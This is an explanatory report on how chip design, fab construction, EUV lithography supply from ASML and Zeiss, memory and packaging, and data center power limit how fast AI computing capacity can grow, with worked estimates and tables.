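Suppose design takes 18 months and everything from making the masks through qualification takes another nine. If AI halved the design time, the total would fall from 27 months to 18. Even if AI designed the chip instantly, the project would still take nine months. AI might save more time by preventing mistakes, because a serious fault in the finished chip can mean new masks and another pass through the fab.

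New manufacturing processes face a longer delay because they depend on trials with real wafers. Better predictions would let engineers run fewer trials, but each trial would take just as long. Davidson and colleagues note that when the improvement is in the lithography machines, someone has to build the new machines and install them in fabs before production can start.

A better chip design raises total computing power by less than it improves each new chip, because older chips remain in use. Suppose the world's AI chips provide 1 unit of computing power and fabs add another unit each year. With the old design, the total after a year is 2 units. If all of that year's chips are twice as powerful, they add 2 units and the total is 3, which is 1.5 times what it would have been with the old design.

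The gain approaches 2 only as new chips come to outnumber old ones. The table continues the example, assuming chip production doubles each year.

| Years after launch | Total with the old design | Total with the new design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 1.75 times |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 1.88 times |

If production grew more slowly, the gain would take longer to approach 2. A late launch also reduces the gain. If the fabs switched to the new design halfway through the first year, the year-end total would be 2.5 units, a gain of only 1.25 times. If AI finished the design six months earlier, the total would be 3 units, which is 20% more computing power from the same fabs.

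## Building chip factories

Better chip designs get more computing power out of existing fabs, but once those fabs are full, further growth requires new ones. According to SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that a fab generally takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". At that pace, a fab begun in January 2027 would start production between early 2029 and early 2030 and reach full output between early 2030 and early 2032.

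### From bare land to full output

A chip company first needs a site with plenty of water and electricity, and with little ground vibration because the machines are so precise. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2021) reports that a modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and that the most advanced ones can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. The supply also has to be steady. A power failure in Texas in February 2021 closed several chip factories for weeks and cost Samsung over $270 million. Permits for a large US fab can take 12 to 18 months, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*.

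Builders then put up the shell, which accounts for 20–40% of the cost of a new fab. Inside it they build the cleanroom, where filters remove dust that would ruin the chips, and lay pipes for purified water, gases and chemicals. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* cites estimates from Exyte, which builds fabs, that construction takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Exyte says American projects take longer because permits are slow and crews don't work around the clock.

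Technicians then install and connect the manufacturing machines, and engineers run test wafers until each machine, and then the whole process, works reliably, a step called qualification. According to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by mid-October 2026 and planned to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Installation and qualification there should therefore take roughly nine months to a year.

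Even then, the fab is far from full output. Some machines have not yet arrived, and the yield, the share of chips that work, is often low. Suppose a fab processes 20,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large processors. At a yield of 40%, it makes 480,000 working processors a month. If engineers trace enough defects to raise the yield to 80%, the same machines make 960,000.

Production on a new chip process can take years to ramp up. TSMC's most advanced process, 2-nanometre, went into volume production in late 2025 and brought in 8% of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, so production will still be ramping up two years after it started.

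### How long fabs have taken

VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, a little under two years.

| Region | Average construction time, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days |
| South Korea | 620 days |
| Taiwan | 654 days |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 days |
| China | 701 days |
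| Americas | 736 days |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days |

These figures leave out permits obtained beforehand and the production ramp-up afterwards. They also leave out extensions to existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung often use to add capacity.

The average American build time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. VerWey partly blames American permits, but build times are measured from the start of construction, so permits can explain the slowdown only where they delayed work already under way. Practice may also matter, since China built 95 of these fabs in the 2010s and the United States built 22.

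A fab's size made surprisingly little difference to how long it took to build. The data include more than 50 fabs that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month, and their average construction time ranged from 655 to 731 days, depending on the region. With enough workers and equipment, builders can apparently put up a very large fab about as fast as an ordinary one.

TSMC's current projects fit this record. In October 2026, the company announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). That is only 15 to 20 months after the announcement, though TSMC may have prepared the site earlier. TrendForce found that TSMC's first Arizona fab was delayed by a year, but that the second is slightly ahead of its revised plan. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC had started building the third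 by January 2026 and expects production there in 2028 at the earliest.

### Terafab

Elon Musk considers this pace too slow. His companies Tesla and SpaceX are planning Terafab, a plant in Grimes County, Texas, that would make, package and test processors and memory on one site. "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," he said in a March speech reported by Fortune (2026).

Terafab's eventual goal is to produce a terawatt of computing power a year, meaning chips that would together draw a trillion watts, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin* (Jacobs, 2026) reports an initial target of 100,000 wafers a month and an eventual target of a million. The planned floor area is more than 100 million square feet, over five times that of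 the largest building in the world, according to Pressecop24's *TEXAS* (2026).

The companies have started with something much smaller. The first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026). By comparison, TSMC is spending $65 billion on its first three Arizona fabs, or about $22 billion each. Construction in Grimes County officially began in October 2026, and by late November contractors had cleared land and widened access roads. In early December, *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reported that SpaceX had filed for construction permits. Tesla is also building a $3 billion research fab near Austin, which Tom's Hardware says will process a few thousand wafers a month to test new manufacturing methods.

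Musk hopes for a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production by the third quarter of 2028. He called the schedule "very aggressive" and said it had "big error bars". It allows 21 to 24 months from October 2026, close to the historical world average. At the American average for the 2010s, production would begin in April 2029. Terafab's planned size is therefore more unusual than its schedule, though an average time would be impressive for companies that have never built a fab.

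The manufacturing process may also arrive too late. Musk plans to use Intel's 14A, which Intel doesn't expect to use for high-volume production until 2029, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon's Terafab Is Moving at "Light Speed"* (2026). TSMC has discussed using some of Terafab's capacity, but Wei says TSMC would have to operate any shared fab, and Musk says his companies will run their own. Musk also has a history of missed deadlines, as Fortune notes. Terafab is evidence of demand for much faster expansion, but it hasn't yet shown that anyone can achieve it.

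### Moving capacity to AI and adding more

Existing fabs can also increase AI chip output by making AI chips instead of processors for phones and computers. This is faster than building new fabs, but customers still have to wait. Tesla, for example, sent the design of its AI5 chip to TSMC and Samsung in April 2026 and doesn't expect volume production until mid-2027.

Reallocating wafers from other chips to AI chips can increase AI chip output only once. If AI chips use 20% of the wafers from leading-edge fabs, switching the rest to AI would multiply output by five, or 2.3 doublings. If AI chips already use half, switching the rest would only double output. After that, the number of AI chips can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity or improves yields.

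In practice, capacity grows during the reallocation. The table assumes that demand for AI wafers doubles every year, as Nvidia's AI chip revenue had been doing when Davidson and colleagues made their estimates. Total capacity starts at 100 units and grows by 40% a year, similar to TSMC's recent revenue growth.

| Year | All leading-edge wafers | AI wafers, starting from 20 | AI wafers, starting from 50 |
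|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 140 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | 196 | 80 | Limit reached |
| 3 | 274 | 160 | |
| 4 | 384 | 320 | |
| 5 | 538 | Limit reached | |

Starting from a 20% share, AI output can double every year for four years. Starting from 50%, it reaches the limit just before the end of the second year. Growth then falls from 100% a year to 40%. The real limit would probably come sooner, because part of TSMC's revenue growth comes from higher prices.

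The share of wafers already used for AI chips is hard to estimate, because TSMC's sales figures don't separate AI from other high-performance computing. This category, which also includes processors for personal computers and ordinary servers, brought in 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). If all of that revenue came from AI chips, and revenue were proportional to wafers used, reallocation could raise AI chip output by a factor of only 1.5. AI's share is certainly smaller than 68%, but 20% may well be too low. A share between 20% and 60% would leave room for 0.7 to 2.3 doublings of AI chip output.

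Phones, the next largest category, brought in 21% of revenue. If TSMC moved every phone wafer to high-performance computing, output for high-performance computing would rise by about 31%. Revenue from that category grew by 22% in the quarter, and growth at that rate would use up the phone wafers in about four months. The same rate would double the category's revenue in less than a year, compared with about two years for TSMC's total revenue, though one quarter is a short record.

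TSMC is already converting some 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the 3-nanometre process grew from 25% to 33% of its revenue while the 5-nanometre process fell from 36% to 28%, according to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) reports that TSMC is also building more 3-nanometre fabs for AI customers, although it used to stop adding capacity for a process once it reached a target. This change suggests that conversion alone can't meet demand.

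The company has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan. It plans to spend $60–64 billion on expansion in 2026, up from about $41 billion in 2025. Most of the capacity this money pays for won't produce many chips until 2028 or later.

### Memory and packaging

Finished AI chips also need memory and packaging. If processor output rises by 50% but memory output by only 20%, and each AI chip needs as much memory as before, the number of finished AI chips can rise by only 20%.

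Both are in short supply. Wei said in October that TSMC couldn't fully meet demand for CoWoS, its method of mounting processors and memory on a shared base, even though it expands capacity heavily every year. More than 98% of its current large packages work, according to 周, so fixing defects can add very little output and TSMC has to build more packaging lines. The packages are also getting bigger. The largest now in production cover 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, and TSMC plans one with 14 times that area and up to 20 memory stacks for 2028. Larger packages are more powerful, but each one uses more memory and packaging capacity.

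In August 2026 SK Hynix expected the memory shortage to last through 2030. Memory makers can switch lines from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind, but as with processors, this works only until they run out of lines to switch. New plants face the same delays as other fabs. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* reported that environmental reviews and local protests had kept construction from starting at Micron's memory fab in New York, SK Hynix's memory plant in Indiana and Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona.

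### What automation could shorten

Construction is the easiest stage to speed up. A fab takes millions of hours of labor, according to Semiconductor Digest, and robots could work through the night anywhere. If night work and faster permits brought American projects down to Taiwan's 19 months, they would take half as long. Taiwan would gain less because its crews already work around the clock. Companies could also use more robots than the number of workers they can find, but only so many fit on a site, and some jobs have to wait for others. For example, machines can't be installed until the floor has set.

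Companies could save more time by planning ahead. If they used the same design for every fab, they could skip most of the engineering work and order machines for many fabs at once. They could also build empty shells before they needed them. The shell is the smaller part of a fab's cost, so a company confident of future demand might accept the expense. When demand arrived, only installation, qualification and the production ramp would remain.

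The ramp is harder to shorten because it depends on trials with real wafers. If a wafer takes three months to pass through the fab, a team that waits for each result before making the next change gets only four attempts a year. AI could run many trials at once and inspect wafers partway through, but some waits would remain because some defects appear only when later layers are added.

Know-how is another obstacle today. Intel has made chips for decades, yet it has publicly acknowledged difficulties with 18A, the process before 14A. AI could make a large difference here. A company can't send the same experienced engineers to ten new fabs at once, but if an AI system learned to run one fab, the company could copy it to all ten. This would help most if the new fabs used the same process and machines as the first.

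In an optimistic case, a company already has building shells ready, robots install and qualify the machines in six months, and a copied process reaches full output in another six to twelve. The total is 12 to 18 months, compared with Wei's three to five years. These times are all assumptions, and the first few automated fabs would probably take longer. Still, building fabs two or three times faster seems possible with current chip technology. A tenfold speedup doesn't seem possible, because it would leave only four to six months for everything, and a single wafer now spends nearly that long in production. A speedup that large would require a much faster way of making chips, as well as a faster way of building fabs.

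Chip output could grow quickly even if each fab remained slow to build. If a fab took two years to build, but each generation of AI and robots could build four times as many fabs as the last, output would double every year. Builders would then need four times as many chipmaking machines every two years, and these are already scarce. An analyst quoted by Jacobs estimates a new customer would wait a couple of years for one of ASML's EUV lithography machines.

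## Lithography machines and their suppliers

Every wafer of advanced AI processors passes through ASML's EUV machines about 20 times. The number of these machines limits how many advanced chips the world can produce, no matter how many fabs companies build.

### How an EUV machine works

To make EUV light, a laser fires at tiny droplets of molten tin in a vacuum chamber 50,000 times a second, according to the energy analysts Enverus. The first pulses flatten each droplet, and the last heats it until it gives off the light. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with curved mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, but still reflects only about 70% of the light. Less than 3% is left after ten reflections, so a stronger light source lets the machine print faster.

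The light bounces off the mask, which in EUV is also a mirror, and lands on the wafer's light-sensitive coating (the resist). The machine prints an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time until it has covered the wafer. One pass over the whole wafer is called an exposure. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that the mask and wafer accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the force of gravity, yet successive layers have to line up to within about 3 nanometres (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*).

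ASML had EUV partly working in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on the technology. A new competitor would also have to match ASML's suppliers, which the company's *2025 Annual Report* puts at 5,100.

Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the mirrors. Trumpf, also German, makes the laser, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source around it in San Diego. Most of the supplies that fabs need to run the machines come from Japan, where Hoya and AGC make the blank plates for masks, and companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make resists.

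### Output and waiting times

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 (Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026)). In April 2026, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 that year and at least 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) planned to make about 65 in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, or about 85. It was also looking into increasing output by another 30% in 2028, to about 110. In October, the company said its planned output would not meet demand in 2026 or 2027, and that it was looking for ways to add more in 2028 (RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026)).

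ASML doesn't need new cleanrooms for the planned increases because it is getting more out of its existing buildings, partly by assembling each machine faster, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July call with investors. It began a large expansion in Eindhoven in September 2026, but the first phase won't be finished until 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

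By July 2026, ASML had almost all the EUV orders it could fill in 2027, so a new customer would probably have to wait until 2028 (ASML 2026). After building a machine, ASML has to take it apart, fly it to the fab, and rebuild and test it there, which Patel says takes many months.

### How much AI hardware the machines allow

The first step in estimating the ceiling is to work out how many exposures a machine can make in a year:

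exposures per year = wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × share of the time it is running

ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, or about 1.8 million exposures a year if it runs 90% of the time. Patel assumes only 75 wafers an hour, which gives about 0.6 million. Machines do run below their rating, because many layers need more light than the standard test uses and machines sometimes wait for wafers. Many machines in use are also older and slower.

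Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI hardware, meaning enough Nvidia Rubin chips and supporting equipment to draw a billion watts, takes 2 million exposures to make. He also gives the wafer numbers and the figure of 20 exposures per 3-nanometre wafer. The exposure counts for the other two kinds of wafer are rough values that fit his total.

| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
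|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5-nanometre logic | 6,000 | about 15 | 0.09 million |
| Memory | 170,000 | about 5 | 0.85 million |
| All | 231,000 | | about 2 million |

Counting individual dies (the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) gives a lower total. Suppose a 3-nanometre wafer has room for 60 large processor dies and 70% of them work. If an AI accelerator uses two dies and draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, each wafer provides 21 accelerators, which draw 42 kilowatts. A gigawatt of capacity then needs 500,000 accelerators, made from about 24,000 wafers. At 20 exposures per wafer, that is 480,000 exposures. If each accelerator also uses 96 memory dies and a memory wafer yields 300 good ones, the memory needs 160,000 wafers, or 800,000 exposures at five per wafer. Logic and memory together need about 1.3 million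 exposures. Patel's figure for logic is more than twice the one calculated here, probably in part because AI systems also contain central processors and network chips.

Dividing the exposures per gigawatt by the exposures per machine gives the number of machines needed to produce a gigawatt of hardware every year. The middle row uses the speed that *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) assumes in a similar calculation.

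| Wafers per hour | Machines needed at 1.3 million exposures | Machines needed at 2 million exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 160 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 230 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Patel rounds his own result to 3.5 machines per gigawatt, which is probably closer to the truth than the bottom row. He expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026. If EUV machines ran at full rated speed, making the chips for that capacity would occupy at most 22 of the world's roughly 300 machines, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia being the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, it would occupy 70, or about a quarter.

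The next table applies Patel's figure of 3.5 to ASML's plans. It starts from 275 machines, the midpoint of his estimate of 250 to 300 in early 2026, and assumes none are retired.

| End of year | Machines added | Machines in use | Gigawatts a year with a quarter of machine time | Gigawatts a year with all machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | 275 | 20 | 79 |
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24 | 97 |
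| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 30 | 121 |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 38 | 153 |

The number of machines in use grows by about 25% a year, and faster machines could raise the growth in exposures to around 30%. Each exposure also produces more computing power as chips improve. By Patel's figures, Nvidia's chips went from 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the A100, released in 2020, to about 5,000 trillion in Rubin. Since Rubin uses two large dies instead of one, that is about an eightfold gain per die in six years, or 1.4-fold a year. If AI's share of machine time stayed the same, the computing power of each year's new chips could therefore grow about 1.8-fold a year (1.3 × 1.4). This estimate is somewhat high, because newer processes use more EUV exposures per wafer.

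Recent growth has been faster. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. To keep up that pace, AI's share of machine time would have to rise by about 26% a year. A share that started at a quarter would reach half in three years and 100% in six.

ASML's plans therefore don't force growth in AI compute to slow immediately. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030. Patel expects ASML to become the main bottleneck in 2028 or 2029. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate that annual AI chip production will grow 1.3- to 2-fold per year until 2030. The lithography machines alone support only the bottom of that range.

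### Ways round the ceiling

Giving AI chips a larger share of machine time offers the largest near-term gain. This one-time gain would be fourfold if AI's share rose from a quarter to all of it. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025, but about 90% of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. AI's share of logic therefore had much more room to grow than its share of the other two. Patel thinks no more capacity can be taken from phones and personal computers. Yet he also expects yearly phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to 500–600 million by 2027 as AI drives up memory prices, which would free more machine time.

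Faster machines add less, but speeds are still rising. ASML's next model, due in early 2027, will process 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one. ASML expects a more powerful light source to raise this to 330 in 2031, 43% more than the current model. Owners can also upgrade the machines they already have. Many of these upgrades are mostly software and require little downtime, so they are probably the quickest way to get more exposures.

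Another approach is to use fewer exposures. ASML's newer High NA machines collect light from a wider angle, so they can print finer lines. Customers told ASML that one High NA exposure can replace three on some layers. If a wafer needed 20 exposures and six of them printed two such layers, High NA would cut the total to 16, and the same number of exposures would produce 25% more wafers. But High NA prints only half the usual area at a time, which makes large AI processors harder to print. Intel already uses High NA for some layers in volume production, as ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) describes. Samsung plans to follow in 2028, and TSMC, which matters most for AI chips, in 2030 or 2031. New generations of memory need more EUV exposures, which will cancel some of the saving.

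If AI-improved chip designs doubled the useful computing power of each wafer, they would increase compute as much as doubling the number of EUV machines, without the wait for new equipment. The 1.4-fold yearly gain already includes ordinary progress of this kind, so AI would have to push the gain above that rate to raise the ceiling further.

Chipmakers could also return to older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light with a longer wavelength. To print fine lines with these machines, they split one pattern into several coarser ones and print these in turn. Chinese fabs make 7-nanometre chips this way. Patel's interviewer suggested that the world has about as much capacity for 7-nanometre wafers as for 3-nanometre wafers, and that each 7-nanometre wafer might provide half as much computing power. If so, using all the 7-nanometre capacity for AI would add 50% to the computing power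 that the 3-nanometre fabs could produce. Designing and manufacturing new chips for these fabs might take a year or two.

Patel thinks the real gain would be much smaller, because large models run on many chips at once and weaker chips have to exchange more data over slow connections. He puts the difference between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations at about 20-fold for some models. This partly weakens his argument, because the two generations use similar manufacturing processes. Much of the difference therefore comes from design and networking, and engineers could bring some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometre chip. New DUV capacity would also be slow to add. About 50 of the 70 or so printed layers on a 3-nanometre wafer already use DUV, and ASML expects to make only about 130 of its best DUV machines in 2026.

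Other technologies will probably contribute little this decade. Canon sells a machine that stamps the pattern into the resist, but it has not yet replaced EUV for advanced processors. China is developing its own lithography machines, and Patel expects it to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many of them. If China then took as long as ASML did to get from a working machine to mass production, it would be making EUV machines in large numbers around 2035 to 2037. Patel is more confident about Chinese DUV and guesses that China could make about 100 DUV machines a year by 2030.

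### Expanding the suppliers

Mirrors, which Zeiss makes, seem to be the scarcest part of an EUV machine. Zeiss's capacity limits ASML's output, according to the ASML annual report cited in James (2026), *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. Zeiss began expanding its main site at Oberkochen in May 2022 and moved into the first new building in July 2026. That was an office building, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026). New space doesn't raise output immediately, because Zeiss also needs special machines, cleanrooms and trained staff, according to Dir.bg's *Zeiss разширява ключов завод в Германия*.

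Zeiss spends months polishing a single mirror. Workers repeatedly remove a little material and measure the surface, until the remaining errors are smaller than an atom. They measure it in vacuum chambers that weigh more than 150 tonnes, according to *Zeiss расширяет производство сложнейшей оптики, без которой невозможен выпуск 2-нанометровых чипов* (2026).

Zeiss can work on many mirrors at once, so slow polishing doesn't in itself limit output. Patel believes each machine has about 18 mirrors, so 110 machines a year would need nearly 2,000. If each mirror took six months, Zeiss would have about 1,000 in progress at any time. To double output, it would have to double its polishing and measuring equipment or halve the time per mirror. AI could help reduce that time by predicting more accurately where to remove material, so that each mirror needed fewer rounds of correction.

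Skilled labour is the other obstacle, and AI could help more here. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and a company can't quickly train more. Copying a trained AI system would avoid this delay, as it would in fabs. But the robots it directed would still need the polishing machines and vacuum chambers, which other specialised firms have to build. Making this equipment and the buildings for it looks like the slowest step.

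Money is unlikely to hold the suppliers back. The 3.5 EUV machines needed for a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the finished gigawatt, so chip buyers could pay far more for faster delivery. ASML had lent Zeiss €1.91 billion by the end of 2025. Patel thinks a bigger problem is that suppliers didn't believe demand would grow so much. That seems to be changing. In March 2026 he predicted that ASML would make just over 100 machines a year by 2030, and by July the company was considering 110 for 2028.

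With capable robots, the suppliers might double their output every year or two, though the first doubling would probably take longer. The effect on chip production would also start small, because machines already in use would still do most of the printing. If ASML shipped 220 machines in 2028 instead of 110, the number in use at the end of that year would be only 21% higher, at 645 instead of 535. If shipments then doubled every year, about 1,970 machines would be in use by the end of 2030, compared with 755 if shipments stayed at 110 a year.

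## Powering data centers

ASML's planned machines could support enough new AI hardware in 2027 to draw about 30 gigawatts (GW) if a quarter of their time went to AI. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 with 30 megawatts (MW), according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that by November 2026 the largest AI data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply about 1,037 MW to its computing hardware. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

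These figures are for IT power, which covers only the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment add about 20% at sites run by companies like Google and Amazon, and about 40% elsewhere. Epoch AI says about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### From order to operation

A developer needs land and power, either from the grid or from generators on the site. Grid electricity arrives at high voltage, so the developer orders transformers to lower it. The developer also orders switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that direct the current and cut it off when something fails. Crews put up the building, install the cooling equipment, and fill the halls with racks of chips. Epoch AI assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, if power and cooling are ready by then.

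SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the fastest large projects. The table follows the timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which draws on satellite images and company filings.

| Date | IT power | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 0 | Land clearing begins |
| October 2025 | 239 MW | First 110,000 processors running |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | Second 110,000 running |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | At least 220,000 more running |
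| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | Third building complete |

The first chips were running less than eight months after land clearing began. The site already had a building, which saved time. By September 2025 the company had installed 121 chillers and connected a large battery facility. It put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval there was faster.

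Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI projected Colossus 2 would take 12 months to reach gigawatt scale, the fastest of five such sites expected in 2026. It seems to have taken slightly longer. With 40% added for cooling and other equipment, the whole site could draw about 690 MW in April and 1,320 MW in June, so it passed a gigawatt between 13 and 16 months after land clearing. New Carlisle has since overtaken it in power, although Colossus 2 still has more computing capacity.

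Other sites are slower. According to data Epoch AI published in mid-2026, Google's Goodnight site in Texas had no computing capacity in May 2025 and was due to get its first in June 2026. Meta's Hyperion site had none in December 2024 and isn't due to get any until January 2028.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Hyperion should have 3.4 times the capacity that Colossus 2 reached in mid-2026, which would slow the pace to one doubling every ten months. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to slow growth in general. AI companies could once just rent some chips for a new model, but a large increase in computing capacity now requires new data centers and more fabs. Companies also prefer to expand in stages to see whether one investment pays off before making a bigger one.

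### Gas turbines

Many of the largest sites run on natural gas. It is fairly cheap and available all day, and gas plants are quick to build, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. But the wait for a turbine can be up to five years, according to DIGITIMES's *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* (2026). That is several times longer than Colossus 2 took to build, so a developer without a turbine on order can finish a data center years before it has power.

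GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries are the three largest makers of turbines for power plants.

| Company | Orders in late 2026 | Planned expansion | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW, including reservations | From 20 GW a year in 2026 to 30 GW in 2030 | 11% |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW of large turbines | Twice the 2024 capacity for large turbines by 2030 | 12% |
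| Siemens Energy | €164 billion, all products | Revenue growth to 2030 | 12–14% |

GE Vernova would need six years to fill its orders at its 2026 rate of output, based on order figures from Boursorama's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026) and output plans from GE Vernova (2026). The company expects that by the end of 2027 it will be effectively sold out through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). Up to two fifths of the contracts it expects to hold at the end of 2027 would be mostly reservations rather than firm orders, so the queue could shrink if customers changed their plans.

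Penrod (2026) reports the Mitsubishi backlog in *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*. Part of the company's expansion is a $490 million project at its factory in Savannah, Georgia, described in Pattanaik (2026), *Mitsubishi Power reveals $490m expansion of Savannah facility*. The Siemens Energy figures are from wallstreet-online's *Siemens Energy will nach Rekordjahr Tempo hoch halten* (2026). They cover grid equipment and wind power as well as turbines, and higher prices will account for some of the revenue growth.

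Buyers can't easily avoid the wait by choosing smaller turbines, because Kawasaki has about five years of orders for its small and medium models, according to ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026). The shortage is attracting other suppliers. Sonal Patel reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026) that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is selling in the United States again.

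### Transformers and other sources of power

A data center that draws power from the grid avoids the wait for a turbine, but it still needs transformers. In the mid-2020s, buyers of the largest transformers commonly waited two to four years. GE Vernova's electrical equipment business took $900 million of orders from large data centers in the first nine months of 2025, up from $600 million in all of 2024, according to Utility Dive (2025). In the first half of 2026, data centers ordered over $5 billion of equipment from the business. The company bought the transformer maker Prolec in February 2026 and is investing in its factories, but it doesn't expect a large increase in their output until 2028.

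New power lines can take even longer. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a press article copied by Neon Vagabond, puts transmission projects at about ten years and a typical solar, wind or battery project at about five, including permits and grid studies.

Fuel cells are the fastest new source of steady on-site power to install. Solid oxide fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it, and DIGITIMES says suppliers can install them within months. They can reach 60% efficiency, compared with 31–36% for gas turbines. But large gas plants can also reach about 60% by using the turbine's exhaust heat to make steam.

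The main limit on fuel cells is factory capacity. Bloom Energy, the leading supplier, is aiming for 2–5 GW, and one Oracle project will use 2.45 GW of its cells. Delta Electronics plans to start production at a new gigawatt-scale plant in Taiwan in 2027 or 2028. Doosan Fuel Cell in South Korea has a much smaller factory.

Batteries can also arrive within months, as they did at Colossus 2, but they only store electricity. Batteries and solar panels together could run a data center, but the panels would take up a lot of land. If panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, supplying a constant gigawatt requires at least 4 GW of panels. Covering 14 hours without sun requires 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries, and more to allow for losses. The site would also need spare panels or gas generators for cloudy weeks. Panels are not scarce, since the world installs several hundred gigawatts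 a year.

Nuclear power can't add much this decade. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about ten years to build. Restarting a closed reactor is faster, but few are in good enough condition.

### Why manufacturers expand slowly

By Mitsubishi's count, world demand for gas turbines in 2025 was the highest since 2000, during an earlier boom that collapsed within a few years and left manufacturers with far more capacity than they could use. ServerNews' *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries модернизирует производство газовых турбин* reports that large turbine makers have been limiting investment in case data centers grow less than expected. But Penrod's *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities* (2026) reports that Mitsubishi's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, told investors that losing some of the projected demand would have a "limited" effect because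 other customers also need more electricity.

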